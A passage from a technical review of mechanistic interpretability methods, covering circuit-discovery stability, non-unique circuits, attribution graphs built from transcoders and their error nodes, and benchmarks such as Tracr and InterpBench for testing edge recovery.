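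They used both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The heads and MLPs in a circuit therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

Li and Subramani then asked whether a task's circuit recurs across prompts and whether it is specific to that task. To test specificity, they set the task's own circuit to zero, did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the losses in accuracy.

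| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of all prompts | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 (EAP-IG), 5.4 (RelP) | 29.4 (EAP-IG), 26.8 (RelP) |

Coarse circuits are stable largely because they contain the same general-purpose components whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three attention heads appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and one of those heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. An edge between two such components may be real and appear in every resample, yet explain nothing about how the model does a particular task. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features resembled the neuron circuits, so they were not both stable and task-specific either.

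This also affects how to interpret the heads that Merullo and colleagues found two tasks share. Li and Subramani object that such overlap could come from components that every task needs, rather than from a shared algorithm. The objection is much weaker against Merullo and colleagues' intervention, which tested a prediction from one task on the other.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More prompts and better approximations would reduce the errors described so far, but they would not help if several circuits fit the evidence equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph with all other nodes and edges removed, and found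 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, consistent with the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

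A perfect circuit did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by an edge that has no effect, and the count doesn't imply 85 unrelated mechanisms. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

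Faithfulness tests check whether a subgraph can produce the right output when it runs alone, which is weak evidence of what happens inside the intact network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with two pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Faithfulness does not identify the circuit in this example, even with a preference for small circuits, but interventions on single components do.

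The earlier OR case becomes such a system if both of its causes, A and B, copy an input X. The circuit through A and the circuit through B each give the right output for every X, and they are equally small, so we can't choose between them by size. If A is set to zero in the intact network while X is 1, the output stays at 1, but the circuit through A alone predicts 0. Setting B to zero refutes the circuit through B alone in the same way. The circuit with both pathways predicts every result.

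So no single circuit could be identified until the experimenter added interventions, and that circuit included all the edges. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states the general rule that dropping experiments can only enlarge the set of explanations that fit exactly. In a large network, choosing the experiments is difficult because nobody knows in advance which pathways can replace each other, or on which prompts.

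### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues extended the argument to GPT-2 and the indirect object task. Their search trains a keep-or-drop setting for every edge until the kept edges can do the task with all other edges set to zero. They call such a subgraph a sheaf. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

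The two sheaves in Chen and colleagues' main example had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both chose the right name over the wrong one on every prompt. Chen and colleagues also report a sheaf with just three edges. None of the three was indispensable, because the search still found good sheaves when any one was excluded. They conclude that several mechanisms for a task coexist when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage.

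When Chen and colleagues removed the first sheaf's edges and kept all the others, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between the two names. The remaining graph still contained 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, along with about 30,000 others. The second sheaf does the task perfectly by itself, so either the 96 shared edges that were removed are essential to it, or the other edges interfere. In both cases, its success in isolation is poor evidence that it can do the task inside the network.

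Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The sheaves share twice as many, despite the penalty. Some edges may be hard to do without, or both searches may just tend to select edges from the same busy layers.

A search that trains tens of thousands of keep-or-drop settings has many ways to build a working circuit, and setting about 96% of the edges to zero puts the network in a state that no prompt produces. The result is strong evidence that task performance alone does not identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that the intact model runs several mechanisms side by side.

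### Can one mechanism unite different circuits?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits can express the same mechanism. This is plausible for the indirect object task. Suppose one search returns an edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, and another returns an edge from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. The circuits share no edge, but they match at the level of head groups because both describe S-inhibition heads that steer name movers.

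When two searches find different edges between the same two groups of components, their agreement supports an arrow between the groups but adds no support for either edge, since each search missed the edge the other found. Similarly, circuits that route a signal from A to B through different mediators support the claim that A influences B, but they have no edges in common along the way.

Grouping also raises agreement automatically. If all components belong to one group, any two circuits agree. A researcher who relies on groups should therefore compare the overlap with that for random groups of the same sizes, and test whether the members of each group do the same job. In the example, that test would involve giving head 9.6 the signal that normally reaches head 9.9 and checking that its attention shifts in the same way.

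Rival circuits cast less doubt on a single edge than on a complete circuit. Patching only head 8.6's contribution to the input of head 9.9 in the intact model can show whether 9.9 responds to it on given prompts. The result is the same even if one good circuit includes the edge and another omits it. A faithful circuit can omit an edge that is active in the model or include one that is inactive.

### What to report with an edge

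A report on a circuit should give each edge's exact effect on prompts that the search did not use. The search selects edges with high scores, some of which are high by chance, so the effect measured on the original prompts tends to be too large. The report should also give a confidence interval for the average effect, along with either the spread across prompts or the share of prompts on which the effect changes sign.

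Each edge should also be reported with its selection frequency, the share of resampled datasets for which the search finds it. For calling a whole circuit stable, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. None of the averages in their data experiments reached that level. Repeating the count with different estimators and replacement values would reveal edges that depend on one setting. But a high frequency does not rule out an error that recurs every time. If the gradient underrates head 4.11 on most prompts, the search will keep omitting it across resamples, so the frequency should be reported alongside an exact measurement.

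The last comparison is with a null model, a network or set of edges in which the proposed mechanism should be absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In its experiments, simple classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT far better than chance, but no layer's classifier did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

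For a result $T$ and $B$ null networks, the recommended test is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results at least as large as } T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. Testing 32,491 edges separately at the usual 0.05 level would produce about 1,600 false discoveries, and a Bonferroni correction would require about 650,000 null networks. Comparing each edge's score with the largest edge score in each null network makes 20 networks enough for the whole graph.

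A useful null must be hard to beat. A fully random network can't do the task, so its metric may hardly move between the clean and corrupted prompts, and nearly any edge in the trained model would then beat it. Randomising one block at a time, or expressing each effect as a share of the total change, makes the test harder to pass. Within the trained model, comparing the edge with random edges between the same layers shows whether its effect is unusual for its position, and scoring it on unrelated tasks shows whether it is specific to this behaviour or used in every task.

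## Attribution graphs and the parts of the model they leave out

The searches described so far mostly treat a whole head or MLP as one node, though many of these components do several jobs. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are learned features, which are much smaller. Unlike in path patching, the weights of the edges entering a feature add up exactly to the input that makes it fire. But this holds in a rewritten copy of the model, which can reach the same output by different steps than the original.

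### Features that stand in for an MLP

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature fires, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstructed activation in proportion to that strength. A transcoder has the same parts. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an autoencoder reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

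The difference matters for edges because MLPs are nonlinear. An autoencoder feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through the MLP's neurons, and researchers have to estimate this effect separately for each input (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026, *DifFRACT*). Transcoder features replace the neurons, so no MLP remains between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

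$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 fired on an average token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the figures were 30 million features, 235 per token and 21.7%.

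### Building the graph

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) and its normalisation scales.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder features that fire on this prompt.
3. At each layer and token, add an error node that holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
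4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values. The heads still carry content from token to token, but in fixed proportions.
5. Compute the weight of every edge into each feature and output logit.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Steps 2 to 4 produce what *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls a local replacement model, which behaves identically to the original, but only on the given input. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature starts to fire. The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the weight

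$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ adds up all the routes from one place to the other through residual connections and frozen heads. With an ordinary transcoder, which writes to one layer only, the sum has a single term.

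Suppose $s$ fires at 3 on an earlier token and writes $(1, 2)$. A head copies this to the current token with an attention weight of 0.5, and $t$ reads it with the encoder vector $(2, 1)$. The edge weight is $3 \times 0.5 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) = 6$. If an error node contributes 2 and the constant terms sum to −1, the pre-activation of $t$ (its input before the threshold) is 7.

Each edge represents a direct effect relative to the other features, because the calculation holds all the features in between constant. The effect can still pass through attention heads, much as edges in the indirect object circuit could pass through MLPs.

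The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt contains a path from each of the last three words in the name. For example, features for "Digital" excite features that promote a D in the right position, and these excite features that promote "DAG".

Pruning needs a measure of influence along all paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Incoming weights of 6, −3 and 1, for instance, become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled weights, the influence of every node on every other is

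$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The formula applies only to features that fire on the prompt, because a large fixed weight between two features isn't evidence that the model uses that connection. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together.

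### An exact sum does not make an edge real

The error nodes make the local replacement model match the original whatever the quality of the transcoder. A transcoder with random features would pass the same check, because the error nodes would supply whatever it got wrong. Without them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. (The test used prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.)

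Error nodes can also hide that an edge is false. Suppose an MLP contributes nothing to B's input, but a badly trained transcoder feature adds 3 to B's input. The error node then adds −3. B's total input is correct, but the graph contains an edge of weight 3 from a feature that corresponds to nothing in the MLP.

Cross-layer features can also make an indirect effect look direct. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with one transcoder per layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The cross-layer graph reduced this path to features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the model. If the model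 really works through the steps in the per-layer graph, the cross-layer edges skip them. Researchers can test for this in toy models with known wiring.

### How each omission affects the edges

| Omitted part | Effect on edges | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the error nodes | Missing edges into them, and path weights that are too small or too large | Better transcoders, or the model's own neurons |
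| Formation of attention patterns | Missing edges to whatever determines where a head attends, and wrong weights for large changes | Attribute attention scores to pairs of features |
| Changes in normalisation | Wrong sizes for predicted effects | Let the scale change in a second test |
| Concepts without a feature of their own | Edges that start from an error node or an overly narrow feature | Group related features |
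| Features that do not fire | Missing edges, especially inhibitory ones | Compare with a prompt on which they fire |
| Pruned or unexplored nodes | Missing routes | Lower the threshold, and report the total weight dropped |

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the copy treats their values as constants. Suppose an MLP computes $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A)$ and B equals $m$. When A is 2, B is 4. If the transcoder misses $m$ completely, the error node supplies all 4 units and the graph has no path from A to B, even though setting A to 0 in the original model also sets B to 0. If the transcoder captures 3 of the 4 units, the path appears with a weight of 3, which still understates A's influence.

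Error nodes can dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled capitalization and spelling, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the features behind the refusal got their input.

Attribution graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, because they hold those patterns fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attends to that token. An induction head attends to it because the token before it matches the current token, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could find this. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph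 traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Suppose a head reads content $c = 10$ with attention weight 0.8, so it delivers 8 units to B. Another feature, $s$, raised the attention weight from 0.2 to 0.8. Because the graph freezes attention weights, it gives $c$ an edge of 8 and $s$ no edge, although removing $s$ would lower B by 6. The edge weight for $c$ can be wrong too. If the attention weight is instead $0.2 + 0.06c$, halving $c$ lowers B from 8 to 2.5, while the frozen graph implies a drop to only 4.

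A head's attention score depends on a product of what it reads at two positions. If features write $\sum_i a_i d_i$ at the position that attends and $\sum_j a_j d_j$ at the position it attends to, their part of the score is proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j$$

Each term in an attention score belongs to a pair of features, so 100 active features at each position give 10,000 terms per head. Ameisen and colleagues propose attributing scores to these pairs but warn that the mechanism may be spread over several heads. An attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens, because attention to one token leaves less for the others. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building attribution graphs, cites a study on this problem, *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*.

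Missing features cause subtler errors. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all of them. The dictionary had split "say 'during'" into narrower features, so edges for the same general step started from different nodes on different prompts. The researchers group such features by hand into supernodes, which makes the graph readable but leaves the choice of groups to the researcher.

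A feature may also matter because another feature has switched it off. When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a name, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. By default, the graph omits the suppressed features because they don't fire. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Mazur and colleagues trace a target's pre-activation instead of its activation, so they can also explain a target that stays below its threshold, if they already know which one to examine.

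Pruning a node removes the routes through it and, unlike latent projection, adds no edges to replace them. The surviving edges keep their weights. Limits on computation have a similar effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes attributions for only the 7,500 most influential features. Mazur and colleagues compute incoming edges for at most 1,000 nodes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end processor, and collect the contributions of unexplored features in separate truncation-error nodes.

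Error nodes show how much of a target's input remains unexplained. Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1-schnell, an image generator that processes the text prompt and the image in parallel streams. For targets in the text stream, features supplied 84% of the input that the graph was meant to explain. For targets in the image stream, features supplied 46%, error nodes of both kinds 30%, and the model's input embeddings 12%. The rest fell below a threshold or was pruned. These figures cover only the edges that enter the target directly, so an error node further back can still interrupt a path that appears well explained at its end.

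### The causal role of autoencoder errors

Marks and colleagues developed sparse feature circuits before attribution graphs. They use autoencoders for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of each layer, and treat both the features and the reconstruction errors as nodes. They score nodes and edges with gradients, much like edge attribution patching, and keep those above a threshold.

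Removing the residual stream's error nodes did much more damage than removing those of the MLPs and attention layers on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the model must choose between "go" and "goes". One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers. An error there can contain anything the autoencoder failed to capture from any of those layers, while an MLP's error covers only that MLP's contribution.

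Removing the errors could cause this damage even if they carry no useful information, because later layers then receive an activation unlike those they normally receive. Researchers who repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B therefore patched individual residual error nodes, replacing their values with those from a sentence that needs the other verb form. The model moved towards that form. Disruption alone would not be expected to favour one verb form, so at least some errors seem to carry information about the sentence. A feature-to-feature path that omits them may lack a real mediator.

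The same replication found that an average can hide how often a circuit fails. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes preserved 83% of the model's performance on average. When the researchers kept only prompts on which the model was confident, the figure fell to 53%, and the circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and almost completely failed on the other half. They chose nodes using a gradient estimate that takes less compute than the one Marks and colleagues used, so the result doesn't refute the original circuits.

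### Testing the graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from explained sources. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With one transcoder per layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37. A graph can therefore explain most of the input to its important nodes even when much less of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt.

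Both scores describe the copy. To test the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on FLUX.1-schnell. They ablated the 30 most influential features in each graph one at a time, at a single position, and recorded the pre-activations of the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph.

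| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mazur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 20 prompts | 86 target features |
| Attention during the test | Frozen | Free to respond |
| Prediction | Influence along all paths, ignoring sign | Influence along all paths, ignoring sign |
| Average rank correlation with the measured effect | 0.72 | 0.68 for image targets, 0.55 for text targets |

These correlations are good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence which others, but weaker evidence for individual edges, because the predictions add up all paths between two features. They also test the order of the effects, not their sizes or signs. In the image generator, pairs with similar predicted influence could differ by a factor of ten or more in their measured effects, and the correlation for a single graph ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Mazur and colleagues also note that the 86 targets aren't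 an independent sample, because they came from the team's case studies. In two other image generators, FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-medium, the median correlations were 0.64 and 0.57.

A direct edge can pass such a test almost automatically. Ablating a feature subtracts its decoder vector from the original MLP's output, and the experimenter then reads the result with the target's encoder vector. If attention stays frozen, this nearly repeats the calculation that produced the edge weight. In the earlier example of a false edge, subtracting 3 from an MLP that had written nothing would lower B by 3 and seem to confirm the edge. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem and treat effects further downstream as the real test. If A excites B and B excites C, the test is whether ablating A changes C, because a change in B is nearly guaranteed.

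Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the two models' whole states. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes, which they suspect is due to the frozen normalisation. A long path through the graph is therefore less reliable than a short one, even if every edge on it has a large weight.

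In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimates stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the separation between the paths, but it doesn't establish a precise rule for how the last digit changes. Replacing the 6 with a second 9 would explain 98, but reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, and replacing that 9 with a second 6 would give 92.

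These interventions were often strong. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together, reversed them instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. In the acronym example, reversing one group of features at its original strength had a minor effect on the output, while reversing it at five times that strength had a visible effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that a connection exists, but the results provide little evidence of its normal weight.

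Mazur and colleagues found that the weights in one attribution graph correctly predicted which of the features they tested would affect generated images when suppressed. The graph was for a layer-12 feature that responds to reflections, and one layer-11 feature had about ten times the weight of any other source. Suppressing that feature often weakened or removed the reflection in the image. As a control, they suppressed two layer-11 features with about 1% of its weight, at the same strength, and all 85 test images were unchanged.

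Mazur and colleagues also checked whether graphs add anything to correlations. FLUX.1-schnell tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. For eight prompts of this kind, they suppressed a "red" feature and three others, chosen either from the red feature's graph or for their tendency to fire with it. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for the correlated features, but the difference was not statistically significant. It destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the correlated features. In this model, the graph was useful mainly for avoiding features with unwanted effects.

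A negative edge can be harder to test. One text feature, active on the word "dog", had negative edges to cat features. Inverting it never produced a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features produced one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images, even though each intervention was weaker than when used alone. The null results alone would have been poor grounds for rejecting the negative edges, because producing a cat also required suppressing the dog features.

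### Using the model's own neurons

The simplest way to avoid reconstruction errors is to build the graph from the MLPs' own neurons, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses each neuron's activation before the MLP combines the neurons into its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, these circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP outputs, a common baseline in earlier comparisons.

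They score neurons with relevance patching, which needs a single backward pass. On the subject-verb task that Marks and colleagues used, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly with all other neurons set to their average values. The resulting circuit was as sparse as autoencoder circuits, but it required no dictionary training and had no error nodes to interpret.

Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and compared three ways of weighting their connections. The best method blocked every route through the MLPs in between, so it measured direct effects instead of total ones. Keeping about 100,000 edges preserved over 80% of the behaviour. But the test ablated neurons, not edges, and it removed a neuron only once that neuron had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. The result therefore shows that direct weights are good at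 selecting neurons, but the individual edges remain largely untested.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Ameisen's team had found similar groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. Changing the activity of every group except "state" changed Llama's top answer in the expected way. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The groups are less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder because they were similar across two models and two kinds of node, although people chose and labelled the nodes in both studies.

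The main drawback is readability. Even 257 neurons are hard for a person to interpret, and Arora and colleagues relied on automatically written descriptions and excluded 12 neurons by hand. The edge weights are also less exact than the absence of error nodes suggests. The method treats each neuron's nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier, and where two signals multiply each other, it splits the credit equally between them. If a neuron outputs $2 \times 3 = 6$, each input receives a score of 3. These scores add up to the correct total, but they don't predict the effect of an ablation, because removing either input would eliminate all 6.

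Neurons outside the selected set still run, and the direct weights exclude any influence that passes through them, so omitting these neurons leaves routes out of the graph but doesn't create false direct edges. The method also freezes attention patterns and normalisation scales, as transcoder graphs do, so a neuron that changes where a head attends will have no edge for that effect. An experimenter can look for this effect by patching the neuron in the original model twice, once with attention free to respond and once with it frozen, and comparing the change in the receiving neuron.

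## Tests on networks whose wiring is known

A method can report an edge that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Counting these errors requires a complete list of the true edges, which nobody has for GPT-2 small or any other network that learned its wiring through ordinary training. Exact patching can't supply the list, because its results depend on the prompts, the replacement values and the components held fixed. Even an exhaustive search of a small XOR network found 85 circuits that all worked perfectly.

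Researchers often use the indirect object circuit as ground truth. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing components of GPT-2 small with their values on other prompts, over 10,000 samples. Replacing some components outside the circuit changed the answer more often than replacing some inside it. Replacing the first MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied the MLPs individually. If a search reports an edge from this MLP, comparing it with their circuit can't show whether the edge is a discovery or an error.

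The alternative is to choose the wiring first, build a network that has it, and then see which edges a method recovers.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately, such as multiplying every value by 3, becomes an MLP. An operation that selects some positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The compiler works in six steps:

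1. Trace the program to obtain a graph of its operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP or a head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of the example programs computes, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP first writes the variable `is_x`, which is 1 for an "x" and 0 for any other token. A head in the next layer averages `is_x` over the tokens so far. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and the result.

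If a researcher leaves the MLP off the list of nodes, the graph gains an edge from the token to the head, even though the compiled weights show that the head averages values read from `is_x`.

Compiled models are unusually easy to analyse. According to Gupta and colleagues, most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. The models have no normalisation layers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their interaction effects are mostly close to zero. Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share dimensions. But components that are zero in the original model stay zero in the compressed one.

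### Training a network around a circuit

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that look more like naturally trained ones. Eighty-five carry out Tracr programs, and one does a simplified version of the indirect object task. Gupta and colleagues built on interchange intervention training, which assigns each node of the planned circuit to a component of the network. During training, a node and its assigned component both take their values from a second input, and training penalizes any difference between the circuit's output and the network's.

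This method never tests the components outside the circuit. Suppose the planned circuit is a single node that computes $3x+2$, but the network has three nodes that compute $3x+2$, $x$ and $-x$, and its output is their sum. The last two cancel, so replacing the first node's value always gives the right output and training has nothing to correct. But if $x$ is 1 and we give the second node its value for $x=4$, the output rises from 5 to 8, which shows that a node outside the circuit affects the output.

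The strict version used for InterpBench penalises this too. Each training step has three parts:

- Replace a component in the circuit and require the output that the circuit predicts.
- Replace a component outside the circuit and require the original output.
- Run the network without an intervention and require the correct output.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program models in detail. In 11 of them, replacing any component in the circuit always changed the answer. Replacing components outside the circuit changed the answer in at most 9% of cases, and in most models it never did. However, one model's circuit included a component with no measurable effect, so a search based on single replacements would miss it.

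The wiring is also less certain than in a compiled model. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero (zero ablation) instead of using their values from other inputs, some components outside the circuit mattered. In one model, zeroing the median outside component changed the answer in 75% of cases. Such a component can write a constant that later components rely on. Its value on another input contains the same constant, so training does not expose the dependence. Gupta and colleagues say the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

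The training replaces whole components, so an edge that is not in the plan can survive if it does not affect the output under those replacements. A method that correctly identified this edge would lose points.

### How search methods score on edges

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, edge attribution patching with and without integrated gradients, and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that trains a keep-or-drop setting for every node and one that trains a setting for every edge. They scored each method by its ROC-AUC for ranking true edges above false ones.

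ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. Its advantage over node-level probing had a p-value of about 0.0004, and a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time. In an earlier comparison on a handful of circuits, mostly found by hand, the two methods had performed about equally. Plain EAP did poorly, but on one of the 16 models every other method beat ACDC.

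Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models can easily miss a moderate difference. Plain EAP's poor result may reflect the benchmark more than the method. EAP depends on gradients, and training the models to perfect accuracy made their gradients very small. Other networks may not have this problem.

A search can also have a high ROC-AUC when most of the edges it reports are false. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible edges, of which 20 are real, and a search keeps 18 of the real ones and 5% of the others. It reports 18 true edges and 49 false ones, so almost three quarters of its graph is wrong, yet the ROC-AUC of its ranking would normally be above 0.9. Anyone deciding whether to believe a particular edge needs to know what fraction of the reported edges are false at the threshold used.

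Researchers may also choose the wrong graph from several candidates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that finding a good circuit helps little if the score used to select the final circuit ranks a worse candidate higher. It uses InterpBench's circuits to build comparisons that test selection separately from search.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to succeed on a large language model. This seems right, apart from the gradients. Success is much less informative than failure, because each InterpBench model runs a single algorithm, while a language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks and may compensate for the damage an experiment causes. And the searches could consider every head and MLP, so their scores don't measure how leaving a component out of the search affects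 the remaining edges.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Attribution graphs can lose an intermediate step even when they cover every layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The researchers set its weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

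$$
\begin{aligned}
e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\
g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),\\
i &= \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)
\end{aligned}
$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, one of $g$ and $h$ is 1. The answer $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ. All nine values have their own dimensions in the residual stream, so we know exactly which values each neuron reads.

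The researchers trained transcoders of both kinds on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the answer was true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features, and eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each fired on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. Each of the other four fired when one of the pairs was equal.

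| Edge | Real network | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs → intermediate values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate values → answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inputs → answer, skipping the intermediate values | No | No | Yes |

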